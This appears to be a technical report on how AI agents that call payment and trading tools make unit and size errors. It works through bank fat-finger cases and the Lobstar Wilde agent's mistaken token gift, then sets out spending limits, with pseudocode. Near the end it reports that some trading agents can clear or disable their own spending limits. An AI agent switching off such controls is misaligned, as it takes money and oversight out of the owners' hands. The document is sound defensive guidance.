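Li and colleagues argue that the content of an error message determines whether an agent can repair its call. The gateway's rejections named the parameter and its permitted values, while all 14 rejections from the vendors reported only invalid input. For amounts, tianpan.co recommends stating the unit and the result, for example that 4200 in this field would refund $42.00. Neither source measured how often such messages lead to a correct second attempt.

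### Arguments that carry their unit

Since validation can't tell cents from dollars, the next best step is to make the unit hard to mistake. A developer can rewrite ambiguous arguments in several ways:

| Before | After | What the change makes clear |
|---|---|---|
| `"amount": 48000` | `"amount_cents": 48000` | Cents, not dollars |
| `"amount": 48000` | `"total": {"amount_minor": 48000, "currency": "USD"}` | The currency and its smallest unit |
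| `"discount": 5` | `"discount_percent": 5` | Percent, not a fraction |
| `"price": 4.35` | `"price_usd": "4.35"` | An exact decimal in dollars |
| `"timeout": 30` | `"timeout": "PT30S"` | Seconds, not milliseconds |

Putting the unit in a field's name takes almost no effort. Google's *Quantities*, a rule for API designers, requires the unit at the end of the name, as in `distance_km`. An essay on tianpan.co argues that this should help models in particular, because a model has to write the name immediately before the number but may have read the field's description thousands of tokens earlier. The argument is plausible, but the essay offers no data.

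A better parameter name makes errors less likely but does not detect them. The call `"amount_cents": 480` for a $480 invoice still passes the schema. *JSON Structure* (Vasters, 2026) proposes `unit` and `currency` keywords for a newer schema language, but these are also labels that do not affect validation.

### Currencies with zero or three decimals

An amount in minor units, the smallest units of a currency, can't be interpreted without knowing the currency. 48000 is 480 US dollars, 48,000 Japanese yen, which have no decimals, or 48 Kuwaiti dinars. Datatrans' *Currency codes* lists seven currencies with three decimals, including the Kuwaiti, Bahraini and Jordanian dinars. A program that always multiplies by 100 to get minor units charges a Japanese customer 100 times too much and a Kuwaiti customer a tenth of the right amount.

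Payment companies also follow different conventions. Datatrans and Stripe take minor units. Tazapay's *Decimal Currencies* requires a whole number that includes two decimal places, whatever the currency. IXOPAY's *Currencies* asks for ordinary decimal amounts. The same two payments therefore need different values:

| Service | Value for $480 | Value for ¥48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 48000 | 48000 |
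| Datatrans | 48000 | 48000 |
| Tazapay | 48000 | 4800000 |
| IXOPAY | 480.00 | 48000 |

Two services that both use minor units can still encode the same amount differently. The Icelandic króna no longer has decimals, so Datatrans represents a charge of 5 krónur as 5. Stripe keeps the old two-decimal form for compatibility and represents the same charge as 500. Conventions can also differ within one company. Adyen's *Currency codes* requires minor units in every Adyen API except the Terminal API.

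A lookup table in the tool's code, with one entry for each currency at each payment service, is much safer than relying on the model, even though its training data may include all of these conventions.

### Exact decimals, durations and typed quantities

Many programs store decimals in binary floating point, which can't represent most of them exactly. In that format, 4.35 × 100 comes out as 434.99999999999994, so a program that converts $4.35 to cents and drops the fraction charges 434 cents instead of 435. A schema does not prevent this. JSON Schema (2022) explains that a JSON number can have any number of digits, even if the receiving program's language can't handle them.

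Whole numbers of cents avoid the problem if they aren't too large for the program's number format. A decimal written as text, such as "4.35", also avoids it if the program reads it with exact decimal arithmetic. Text can also be checked against a pattern such as `^[0-9]+\.[0-9]{2}$`, which requires a decimal point and two digits after it, so "480.00" passes and "48000" fails.

The pattern accepts "48000.00", and `minimum` and `maximum` don't apply to text, so the developer has to test the range in code. The pattern may also work better as a check on the finished value than as a constraint while the model writes it. If the model is writing 48,000 cents and the constraint doesn't let it stop before the decimal point, it may add ".00", which would hide the mistake.

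The international standard ISO 8601 has a notation for lengths of time that includes the unit. "PT30S" is 30 seconds and "PT5M" is five minutes, whereas a bare 300 could be seconds or milliseconds. Without the T, "P5M" means five months. JSON Schema has a `duration` format for such values, but under the IETF draft, validators leave format checks off unless a developer turns them on.

Types inside the tool's code can carry units as well. As tianpan.co points out, the programming language F# treats adding cents to dollars as an error before the program runs. Zuplo's *Building Unit Agnostic APIs* recommends UnitsNet, a library that attaches a unit to each value as it arrives and converts it back to a plain number only when it leaves for another system. Such types protect later calculations only if the first label is correct. If the code mislabels an incoming 48000 as dollars, every later step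 will use the wrong amount.

### Converting exactly once

When an invoice is in dollars and a payment service takes cents, exactly one part of the system has to multiply by 100. If the agent and the tool both do it, a $480 invoice becomes a payment of 4,800,000 cents, or $48,000. If neither does, the payee gets $4.80.

*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a system in which this went wrong. The system reads physics papers for limits on how strongly hypothetical dark matter particles interact with ordinary matter, and converts the limits to a standard form for a public collection. Some papers plot the interaction strength, called the coupling, and others plot its square.

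In an early version of the system, both the model and a conversion program could take the square root, and sometimes both or neither did. The results were wrong by about eight powers of ten, even though the model had read the graphs correctly. For example, a coupling of 10⁻⁸ has a square of 10⁻¹⁶, so a missing square root leaves a value 100 million times too small.

The researchers then had the model return the numbers exactly as plotted and name the quantity, and they used a single reviewed set of rules for all conversions. For one paper that had shown the error, the result was within about 10% of the reference.

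The model could still convert a value and then label it as unconverted, so each conversion rule first tests whether the numbers are plausible for the declared quantity. The couplings are so small that their squares fall in a much lower range. If numbers labelled as squares are in the range for couplings, the program treats the label as wrong and does not take the square root. In one case this prevented an error of six orders of magnitude. The test changed the results for three papers. Two then came within a factor of two of the reference, and the third was still wrong by a factor of about 2,500 because of a separate reading error.

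A range test works less well for money, because dollars and cents differ only by a factor of 100 and their ordinary ranges overlap. A suspicious amount may be genuine, so a payment tool should refuse it or ask about it instead of reinterpreting it. The dark matter system can reinterpret a value because an expert has to approve every result before it enters the collection.

A fixed program does not always convert better than an agent. Yuan and Ramanathan also tested an agent, running on Claude Fable 5, that chose its own methods and wrote its own conversion code. It met their standard for accuracy and completeness on 52.6% of the curves they could assess, compared with 20.9% for the fixed system using the same model. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conversion. The agent also did all of its own conversions, which avoids the confusion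 over which part of the system should do them.

For payments, the simplest arrangement is for the agent to copy the amount and currency as they appear on the invoice and for the tool's code to convert them. The agent then doesn't have to convert units, which some models do incorrectly.

### Intent, account state and usual amounts

A schema describes what a tool accepts and usually stays the same from one call to the next, but the right amount depends on the task. Li and colleagues tested a car-search tool whose description listed the condition as "used or new", although the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts. The calls were valid and returned plausible cars, but not the ones the user wanted.

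Adding the missing code to the schema fixed that problem. The same fix doesn't work for a payment tool, because no list written in advance can identify the amount a particular user wants to pay. If an agent swaps two digits and sends 84,000 cents for a $480 invoice, the call is still valid and in the right unit.

A refund tool's schema also doesn't include the customer's original payment or any earlier refunds, so a limit based on them needs a lookup when the call arrives. An application could instead write a new schema for each task, with the amount not yet refunded as the maximum.

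A general payment tool has to accept both $48 for envelopes and $48,000 for a year's rent. Whether a $48,000 bill from a printer is plausible depends on that printer's past charges, which are in the company's payment records.

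## Fat-finger errors in trading and a comparable error by an agent

A trader can type an extra zero, swap two correct numbers between fields, or pick the wrong unit. An agent can make all of these mistakes, and it can also copy a correct number that describes the wrong thing, such as the whole balance of a wallet instead of the amount of the latest purchase. Software faults like the one that nearly bankrupted the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 are a separate problem, because nobody entered a wrong number.

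### Swapped price and quantity

On 8 December 2005, shares in the recruitment company J-Com began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. A client of Mizuho Securities, a large Japanese broker, wanted to sell one share at 610,000 yen, but a Mizuho employee entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at 1 yen each.

Price times quantity is 610,000 yen for both orders, so a cap on notional value can't distinguish them, but separate checks on price and quantity can. According to The Japan Times (2005), J-Com's offering price was 610,000 yen a share, and the mistaken order was for more than 41 times as many shares as the company had.

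| Check | Order the client wanted | Order Mizuho sent |
|---|---|---|
| Price × quantity | ¥610,000 | ¥610,000 |
| Price against the offering price | Equal | 610,000 times lower |
| Quantity against all J-Com shares | One share | More than 41 times the total |
| Quantity × offering price | ¥610,000 | About ¥372 billion |

As the last row shows, a notional cap would have worked if the software had multiplied the quantity by an independent price instead of the one in the order. The price on a sell order is the minimum the seller will accept, so by typing 1 yen, the employee offered to accept almost any price. Buyers were bidding hundreds of thousands of yen.

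The employee's screen showed a warning, but the employee overrode it. "The warning sign shows up from time to time," a Mizuho spokesman explained in The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005). The employee noticed the mistake 85 seconds after sending the order.

Tokyo's daily price limits would normally have revealed a price of 1 yen as an error, but J-Com had not yet traded, so it had no limits. According to the Tokyo Stock Exchange's later explanation, the order arrived at 9:27 a.m., when buyers were bidding 672,000 yen, and set the opening price at that level. The exchange's system then set limits 100,000 yen above and below the opening price. It changed the price of the huge number of unsold shares from 1 yen to 572,000 yen, the lowest it now allowed, and kept matching them with buyers.

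The new price stopped the shares from selling for even less, but it exposed a fault in the exchange's software. The system could not cancel a repriced order while it was still matching that order with buyers. Mizuho failed to cancel the order three times, then failed again through a more direct connection. The exchange at first blamed Mizuho for leaving the new price out of its cancellation, but later admitted that its own system was at fault.

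A tool that silently adjusts out-of-range values has a similar weakness. If a payment tool with a $10,000 limit reduced the faulty $48,000 payment to $10,000 instead of refusing it, the printer would still receive about 20 times the $480 it was owed, and no error message would alert the agent.

Mizuho bought back most of the shares with its own money, and The Yomiuri Shimbun put its possible loss at up to 30 billion yen. J-Com had raised only $14 million in its offering, while Mizuho had sold $2.7 billion of J-Com stock, according to *Mizuho Securities loses $223m in trading error*. Japan's Financial Services Agency later criticised Mizuho for not training its traders well enough.

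An agent that fills in both a quantity and a limit price can swap them too, and the schema will probably accept the result because both are numbers. Often little happens, as when an agent that should sell 200 shares at $25 offers 25 at $200 and finds no buyers. But if it should sell 25 shares at $200 and offers 200 at $25, it sells eight times as many shares as intended at whatever price buyers are bidding, provided the account holds that many.

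### Samsung Securities and the wrong kind of dividend

On 6 April 2018, the Korean broker Samsung Securities meant to pay employees a dividend of 1,000 won for each company share they owned. An employee typed "shares" instead of "won", and the system credited 1,000 new shares for each one held (The Korea Times, 2018).

The employees received 2,812,950,000 shares, worth 111.9 trillion won at the previous day's closing price, instead of the intended total of about 2.8 billion won. That was dozens of times the number of shares the company's articles of incorporation allowed it to issue, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Securities Acknowledges Liability for 'Ghost Stock' Dividend Incident After 41 Months*.

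The number 1,000 was correct, but its unit was wrong. An error of this kind multiplies the payment by the price of one unit of the asset. A Samsung Securities share cost about 39,800 won, so the payment was about 39,800 times too large. A check that looks only for extra zeros would miss the error, because the employee typed the intended digits.

Sixteen employees sold 5.01 million of the shares, less than 0.2% of the total, but these sales helped push the price down by as much as 11.7%. According to the South Korean Financial Services Commission's *Measures to Improve Stock Trading System* (2018), Samsung Securities took 37 minutes to halt trading in the shares after recognising the error, and almost an hour to remove them from the accounts.

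The regulator fined the firm 144 million won and suspended its chief executive for three months. Compensation cost about 9.5 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Samsung Securities Employees Who Sold 'Ghost Stocks' Receive Increased Fines*. The Korea Times (2021) reports that a court found the firm had no internal mechanism for monitoring its employee dividend system. The Supreme Court later ordered the firm to pay the National Pension Service about 1.86 billion won, half of the losses the courts had assessed, according to The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses*.

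The Financial Services Commission's remedies included a cap on each manual deposit of shares, for example 5% of all shares outstanding. It also told firms to split their dividend software in two, so that one system pays only cash, through the banks, and the other pays only shares.

The same split works for an agent's tools. If one tool pays won and another issues shares, neither needs an argument for the unit, so the agent can't get that argument wrong. The agent can still call the wrong tool, but because the tools are separate, the developer can withhold the more dangerous one from agents that don't need it.

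### Bithumb's bitcoin prizes

Almost eight years later, South Korea's second-largest crypto exchange made nearly the same mistake. At about 7 p.m. on 6 February 2026, Bithumb was paying out promotional prizes totaling 620,000 won, or roughly $400. An employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won. One bitcoin cost 97.64 million won, so the winners received credits worth about 60.5 trillion won, according to The Investor's *Mistaken credits briefly sent bitcoin prices plunging*.

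Bithumb had credited 620,000 bitcoin, more than 14 times as much as it held and about 3,500 times as much as it owned. The exchange held 42,794 bitcoin, of which 42,619 belonged to customers and 175 to the company, according to its most recent quarterly figures, quoted in Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026).

A transfer of that size from a real wallet would have failed for lack of funds, as did the USDC transfer with too many zeros described earlier. But a customer's balance at Bithumb is an entry in the exchange's own database, and the software created the bitcoin credits by recording them there. Samsung Securities had issued its non-existent shares in a similar way. Available funds also don't limit a company's tools for granting store credit, loyalty points or discounts, so these tools need an explicit limit even if the company's bank account is nearly empty.

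According to Bithumb's own timeline, reported in Bloomingbit's *Bithumb*, staff noticed the error at 7:20 p.m., began blocking the affected accounts at 7:35 and finished at 7:40. By then, 86 users had sold 1,788 bitcoin, according to authorities cited by Financial News (2026). Bitcoin's price on Bithumb fell from about 98 million won to 81 million.

Bithumb reversed the other 618,212 credits the same day. By 9 February, it had recovered most of what the users had sold, but 125 bitcoin, worth about 13 billion won, were still missing (Digital Today, 2026). The company made up the shortfall from its own assets and sued four users. It has won three of the cases. The court will rule on the largest, for about 430 million won, on 19 January 2027 (박, 2026, *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고*).

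The Bank of Korea estimated that other customers lost about 1 billion won (The Asia Business Daily, *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident*). Some sold in a panic, while for others the falling price triggered automatic sales or the liquidation of bitcoin-backed loans. Bithumb eventually paid its users about 2.5 billion won in compensation (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

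The Bank of Korea named the wrong unit as the primary cause and the lack of internal controls as the core reason. Staff could make such payments without a supervisor's approval, and Bithumb compared its ledger with its actual wallets only once a day. Its fraud detection system did not work properly. An employee discovered the error only by looking at a test account included in the promotion.

Bithumb had previously required several approvals for such payments. Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026) reports that its chief executive told parliament the company had left this step out while upgrading its systems. He also conceded that, in theory, an employee could have credited 10 million bitcoin. Developers of agent tools can guard against such lapses with an automated test that submits an absurdly large payment after every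 upgrade and checks that the software refuses it.

Inspectors then checked all five major Korean exchanges and found similar weaknesses elsewhere. The Financial Services Commission reports in *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) that three of the five reconciled their ledgers and wallets only every 24 hours. Most had inadequate controls on payouts that staff entered by hand. Exchanges now have to reconcile every five minutes, get a third party to check manual payouts, and automatically block any payout whose unit or quantity doesn't match the plan.

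The last of these rules is the most useful for agents. Someone sets the budget for a promotion before anyone types the payout, so the budget is a reference value that a later slip can't alter. Reconciliation every five minutes would probably have revealed the error sooner than the test account did, but only after customers could trade the coins.

The regulator has not yet announced sanctions against Bithumb. Its review committee postponed its meetings in September, possibly until 2027, according to *FIU 제재심 멈췄다…가상자산 거래소 '사업자 갱신' 해 넘기나* (홍, 2026).

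### Lobstar Wilde's gift

An agent made a comparable error on 22 February 2026. Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, had built an agent called Lobstar Wilde and given it an account on the social network X, permission to trade, and a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana network. Strangers then created a crypto token named LOBSTAR in the agent's honour and sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet.

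When people on X begged for money, the agent often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sent them the tokens. One user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR but sent the user everything in the wallet, 52,439,283 tokens. This appears to be the mistaken tip that Finder's article described.

One of the two explanations ChainCatcher gives is a thousandfold error. ChainCatcher calculated that 4 SOL was worth about 52,439 tokens, and a user on X suggested that the agent had misread the token's decimal places or that the interface had mishandled the number's format. That would make it a base-unit error like those in the Ethereum tests.

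The other explanation comes from Pash, writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent had produced a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider then rejected every request that included the earlier conversation, so Pash had to start a new session. The agent's files survived, but the fact that the wallet already held 5% of all LOBSTAR was only in the lost conversation. The agent's software normally prompts it to save important facts before shortening an overlong conversation, but the crash bypassed that step.

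At Pash's request, the agent read transcripts of its old conversations and resumed its habit of giving tokens to beggars. The transcripts did not restore its knowledge of what the wallet already held. After buying tokens for the new gift, it checked the balance, found 52 million, and treated all of them as tokens it had just bought.

Pash's explanation fits the facts better, because the agent sent exactly what the wallet held. A decimal slip would match the balance only by coincidence. An amount larger than the balance would have made the transfer fail, and a smaller one would have left tokens behind. The number 52,439 may have come from dividing 52,439,283 by a thousand, so the matching digits may not be evidence of a slip.

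The evidence for Pash's account is limited because he is the only first-hand source and he reconstructed the agent's behaviour afterwards. The incident also brought the agent publicity and trading fees. Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, raises the possibility that it was a marketing stunt but argues that the danger is real either way, since the agent had no hard limit on transaction size.

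The lost record doesn't entirely explain the error either. At any of the reported prices, $300 would have bought tens of thousands of tokens, not 52 million. So the agent missed a roughly thousandfold discrepancy, even if a decimal slip didn't cause it.

The possible causes require different fixes. Code that converts token amounts would prevent a decimal slip. For a lost record, Pash suggests checking the balance before and after a transaction. Having the software pass the quantity on the purchase receipt directly to the transfer would be safer still. A cap of, say, $1,000 on any gift would have stopped the transfer whatever the cause.

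### The value of the lost tokens

The tokens the agent gave away were worth about $250,000 according to ForkLog, $441,000 according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), and roughly $450,000 according to Pash's post-mortem. All three figures are paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, and they imply prices between about 0.5 and 0.9 cents a token. The price of such a new token can easily change that much within hours, so the reports probably used prices from different times.

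The recipient got only about $40,000, according to Edge & Node. He tried to sell 5% of all the tokens in existence at once, and there were too few buyers near the quoted price. On average he received less than a tenth of a cent per token.

A dollar limit has to use one of these valuations, but the choice would not have mattered here, because even $40,000 is 125 times the $320 that the user requested. For a smaller error in a thinly traded asset, a developer would do better to use the quoted price, because an estimate of what a hurried seller could get is lower and would let larger transfers through.

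### The simplest check for each error

The table also includes Citigroup's error of May 2022, which the Prudential Regulation Authority describes in the notice cited earlier. A trader typed a sum of money into the field for the number of units.

| Case | Intended | Entered | Ratio | Simplest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, 2005 | 1 share at ¥610,000 | 610,000 shares at ¥1 | 610,000 in quantity, 1 in notional value | Quantity against the company's total shares |
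| Samsung Securities, 2018 | 2.8 billion won | 2.8 billion shares, worth 111.9 trillion won | About 39,800 | Quantity against the number of shares the company may issue |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $58 million | $444 billion | About 7,700 | Hard block on the total value |
| Bithumb, 2026 | 620,000 won | 620,000 bitcoin, worth 60.5 trillion won | About 98 million | Payout against the promotion's budget, in the same unit |
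| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | $320 in tokens | 52.4 million tokens, worth $250,000 to $450,000 | About 780 to 1,400 | Cap on the dollar value of a gift |

Each of these checks compares the entry with a number that the firm or developer already had or could easily have looked up, so none of them requires a forecast or a second model.

The size of an error doesn't reliably predict its cost. Bithumb's error was by far the largest relative to the intended value, but its compensation bill was about $1.6 million, while Mizuho lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Bithumb could delete most of the credits from its own ledger, whereas Mizuho had sold shares to outside buyers on a public exchange and had to buy them back. This is a reason to set tighter limits on an agent's tools for payments that leave the company than for credits that the company can reverse.

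### Errors that never become public

Every case in the table involves a control that was missing, overridden or too weak, but that doesn't mean controls usually fail. If a firm's limits stopped 999 bad orders out of 1,000, outsiders would probably hear only about the one that got through.

An error can also go unnoticed because, by luck, it does no harm. The Yomiuri Shimbun described two earlier orders in Tokyo that swapped price and quantity. In November 2001, UBS Warburg offered 610,000 shares of the advertising company Dentsu at 16 yen instead of 16 shares at 610,000 yen, and apparently lost heavily. A month later, Deutsche Securities made the same kind of mistake with shares in the carmaker Isuzu, but so close to the end of trading that the exchange never processed the order. The Isuzu error is known mainly because a reporter looked for precedents after J-Com.

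Counts of refused orders and cancelled trades would help correct this bias, but comparable public figures are hard to find. Even counts of known incidents can be misleading. Lee reports that the five Korean exchanges told a lawmaker about 57 hacks and system incidents that occurred between 2020 and April 2026, but each exchange used its own definition. Gopax included errors that stopped users from seeing their holdings. Bithumb counted a system failure only if all users had trouble reaching core services for at least ten minutes, which seems to exclude its own bitcoin payout.

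The record of agents' errors is probably even less representative. Lobstar Wilde made its mistake on a public blockchain, in front of thousands of followers, and its developer chose to write about it. A company whose agent overpays a supplier can ask for the money back and has little reason to tell anyone.

The famous cases can therefore show that a particular check would have caught a particular error, but they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of error is. They also can't be used to estimate false blocks, since nobody reports how many correct orders the same check would have stopped. They probably make crude limits look more effective than they are, because each error in the table made at least one number hundreds to millions of times too large, well beyond the hundredfold error of confusing cents with dollars.

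## Limits on the size of one action and on running totals

American and European rules require firms to limit the size of each order and the total across orders, but let the firms set the amounts. A developer who applies such limits to an agent has to decide what to measure, over what period, and who may change the limits.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is Rule 15c3-5, often called the Market Access Rule, adopted by the SEC in 2010. It covers brokers that have direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, or give customers that access. A broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset total credit or capital threshold (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). It must also reject orders that are probably mistakes because they exceed price or size limits or look like duplicates. The broker can apply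 the price and size tests to each order or to all orders in a short period.

The broker must directly and exclusively control these financial limits and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. *Title 17* of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, still listed the rule in July 2026.

The European equivalent is Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Britain kept a version after leaving the EU. Its chapter, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires firms to set a maximum value and a maximum volume for orders, to keep out "uncommonly large" ones. It also requires price collars, which block orders outside set prices, and limits on the number of messages a firm sends. Where appropriate, firms must also limit the exposure of each client,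 trader, trading desk and financial instrument. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, part of the British rulebook, requires exchanges to have their own caps on order value and volume.

Firms have followed these rules unevenly. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* describes how the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined firms' controls after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had the controls, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

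ESMA (2026) then published a briefing for supervisors, which Deloitte describes as non-binding but highly consequential. In it, ESMA tells firms not to rely solely on the exchange's limits. It also expects firms that don't use algorithms to have controls against erroneous orders, such as maximum order values and checks that the firm has enough cash or securities to cover an order.

### What each size limit measures

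The simplest limit caps quantity, such as the number of shares in an order or the number of records an agent may delete, but it doesn't account for price. An order for 200 shares costs $5,000 at $25 a share and $500,000 at $2,500 a share, so an agent that picks the wrong company can spend a hundred times too much without changing the quantity. A cap in base units is even less useful for crypto transfers, because tokens have different numbers of decimal places.

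A cap on notional value solves that problem but, as the J-Com order showed, it misses a swapped price and quantity. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the American rule, gives the milder example of an order for 2,000 shares at $2 entered as 2 shares at $2,000.

An order can also cause a loss much larger than its value. Wang and Saxena describe a trade in put options, which oblige the seller to buy shares at a fixed price if the option's buyer chooses to sell. An agent sells a put with a fixed price of $100 and buys one at $95 as protection, receiving a net $1 a share. On a contract of 100 shares, the most it can lose is $400. Without the second put, it can lose $9,900. The unprotected trade involves fewer contracts, so a check that only counts contracts can't detect the added risk. The check has to calculate the largest possible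 loss.

Traders also compare an order with the average daily volume, the number of shares normally traded in a day. An order to sell 5,000 shares at $2 is worth only $10,000, but it could move the price sharply if the average volume is 8,000 shares. FINRA recommends this check for market orders, which accept whatever price is available, particularly orders in thinly traded securities. The check is less helpful for heavily traded shares. If 50 million shares trade each day at $25, a limit of 1% of daily volume allows an order for $12.5 million, which could be far more than the account can afford.

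Most tools have no market volume, but a developer can use the tool's own volume instead. A company that normally refunds about $1,000 a day can hold any single refund above, say, $500, half its daily volume. The daily volume has to be measured over a period when the agent was working correctly, or a week of inflated refunds would raise the limit.

Another limit compares the amount with what the account holds. The simplest version is a balance check, which Bithumb lacked. A balance check alone still lets an agent send everything in the account, as Lobstar Wilde did. A cap of 10% of the balance would have stopped that gift, but the software has to calculate the percentage from a fixed starting balance. If it uses the current balance, each transfer can take a tenth of what is left, and 22 in a row can remove more than 90% of the money.

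A basket of orders needs a limit on its total value as well as on each order. Fifty orders of $90,000 would each pass a $100,000 cap, although together they are worth $4.5 million. The total should add purchases and sales, because subtracting one from the other would give a basket with $4.5 million of each a total of zero.

A tool that takes a list of payments in one call should check every payment and then the total, and refuse the whole list if either check fails. Checking only the total could miss a $48,000 payment to the printer, which would hardly show in a $2 million payroll. If the tool paid the acceptable lines and rejected the others, the agent might send the full list again and pay some people twice.

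### A cap of $500 and a loss of $25,000

A limit on single actions doesn't limit how often an agent acts. Suppose a shop owes 50 customers refunds of $5 each, $250 in total. The agent writes each amount in cents, but the refund tool takes dollars, so every call is for $500. The tool's cap is $500 per call, so all 50 calls pass and the shop pays out $25,000.

A running limit of $2,000 in 24 hours would allow four of these refunds and block the fifth. The shop would lose $1,980, since it owed those four customers $20 in total. Changing the cap on single calls would be a poor substitute. A cap of $100 would stop this error, but it would also block a correct refund of $120 and still let an agent send 250 wrong payments of $100.

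The period a limit covers also matters. If the total resets at midnight, an agent can spend $2,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $2,000 two minutes later. A rolling limit, which counts the previous 24 hours, prevents this. A second limit over a shorter period, such as $1,000 an hour, would stop the faulty refunds after two payments instead of four. The American rule's test over "a short period of time" serves the same purpose, and the SEC intended it partly to catch malfunctioning trading programs.

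A running limit slows the loss but doesn't correct its cause. If nobody looked into the refusals and the agent resumed each day, it would finish sending the $25,000 on the thirteenth day. The tool must therefore report refusals to a person as well as to the agent. The SEC also suggests an early warning as the total approaches the threshold. For the shop, a warning at $1,500 would arrive with the third refund, before the tool had refused anything.

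### The procedure for a tool call

The tests belong in the tool's own code, or in a separate program through which every call must pass. The following pseudocode applies them to a payment:

```text
pay(call):
    amount = convert_to_cents(call.amount, call.currency)
    if amount <= 0: refuse

    lock the account's spending record
        balance  = read_balance()
        reserved = sum of payments still in progress
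        spent    = sum of payments made in the last 24 hours

        if amount > single_limit:                    refuse
        if amount > balance - reserved:              refuse
        if spent + reserved + amount > daily_limit:  refuse

        reserve(call.id, amount)
    unlock the record

    result = send_payment(call.id, amount)

    if result is "paid":      move the amount from reserved to spent
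    if result is "rejected":  cancel the reservation
    if result is "unknown":   keep the reservation and investigate
```

The conversion comes first so that every test uses the same unit. If a euro is worth $1.20, a payment of €450 costs $540 and should fail a $500 limit, but the number 450 would pass. The test for zero and negative amounts is also necessary because a payment of −$300 would pass every upper limit and reduce the running total, leaving room for other payments.

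If the program can't obtain the exchange rate or the balance, it should fail closed, meaning it should refuse the payment until the data are available. A program that treats a missing total as zero would stop enforcing the running limit whenever the spending record was unavailable.

The payment service may also fail to reply. The program then can't determine whether the money has left, so it keeps the reservation. Cancelling the reservation would free that amount for a second payment while the first might still go through.

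*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version for trading agents. Compliance staff write a rule in English, and a model translates it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When the agent requests a trade, software intercepts the call, reads the available capital, and allows the trade only if Lean can prove that it satisfies the rule.

Even when a proof shows that a trade satisfies the coded rule, the rule may be the wrong one. Rashie's example forbids trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital. If the limit applies to each trade, ten trades can use all the capital. If it applies to the total, the second of two 6% trades should fail. The person who wrote the rule has to choose which reading is meant, and an ordinary comparison in code would enforce either one as well as a proof would.

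### Parallel calls and reserved amounts

An agent can request several calls at once, and several agents can share an account. Without a reservation, two calls that are individually acceptable can together exceed the limit. Suppose the daily limit is $2,000, the agent has already spent $1,600, and two payments of $400 arrive at the same moment:

| Step | First payment | Second payment | Money actually spent |
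|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a total of $1,600 | | $1,600 |
| 2 | | Reads a total of $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 3 | $1,600 + $400 = $2,000, passes | | $1,600 |
| 4 | | $1,600 + $400 = $2,000, passes | $1,600 |
| 5 | Pays and saves a total of $2,000 | | $2,000 |
| 6 | | Pays and saves a total of $2,000 | $2,400 |

The account is now $400 over its limit, but the spending record doesn't show it, because each payment saved the total it had calculated on its own. If the agent made ten such payments in parallel, it would spend $5,600 and the record could still show $2,000.

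In the pseudocode, the lock makes the second payment wait until the program has reserved $400 for the first. The total is then $2,000, so the program refuses the second payment. The program has to hold the lock through both the test and the reservation. If it released the lock between them, both payments could pass the test before it reserved money for either.

Brokers face the same problem when orders are waiting at an exchange. One commenter on the proposed American rule asked the SEC to let brokers count only completed trades. The SEC refused and required brokers to count orders as they enter them, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before the first trade is complete. Article 15 also requires firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it.

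Counting waiting orders in full can overstate the risk, because some trading strategies place many orders and expect only a few to result in trades. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount waiting orders according to the likelihood of a trade, if they keep checking that their estimates are accurate. A payment agent has little use for such a discount, since nearly all of its valid payments should go through.

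A firm can also avoid a shared total by dividing the limit. In the SEC's example, a broker gives a customer a limit of $1,000,000 and access to five exchanges. The broker may set a separate limit of $200,000 at each exchange, but it may not raise one of these limits even if the customer has used little of the others.

A company with five agents and a daily limit of $2,000 could give each agent a daily limit of $400. The agents then don't need a common record, and together they can't exceed $2,000. But one agent may have to refuse a correct payment of $450 while the other four have spent nothing. A shared total with a lock is usually better for a company that already keeps its payments in one database.

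Separate limits are dangerous when nobody adds them up. FINRA criticises firms that rely on several stand-alone control systems without considering the total. An agent with refund, store-credit and bank-transfer tools, each limited to $2,000 a day, can spend $6,000 a day. That total may be acceptable, but the developer should have chosen it.

### Spending limits in current agent products

Wang and Saxena's survey gives the best available count of such limits, although it covers only agents that trade options. Of the 26 systems they scored, 22 can place orders, and 10 of those enforce a limit in code or platform policy, outside the model. In seven more, the agent can clear or disable the limit. The 22 systems fall into three groups:

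| Systems that can place orders | Number | With an enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers' own interfaces for agents | 8 | 3 |
| Open-source projects with at least 20 stars on GitHub | 7 | 1 |
| Open-source projects with fewer stars | 7 | 6 |

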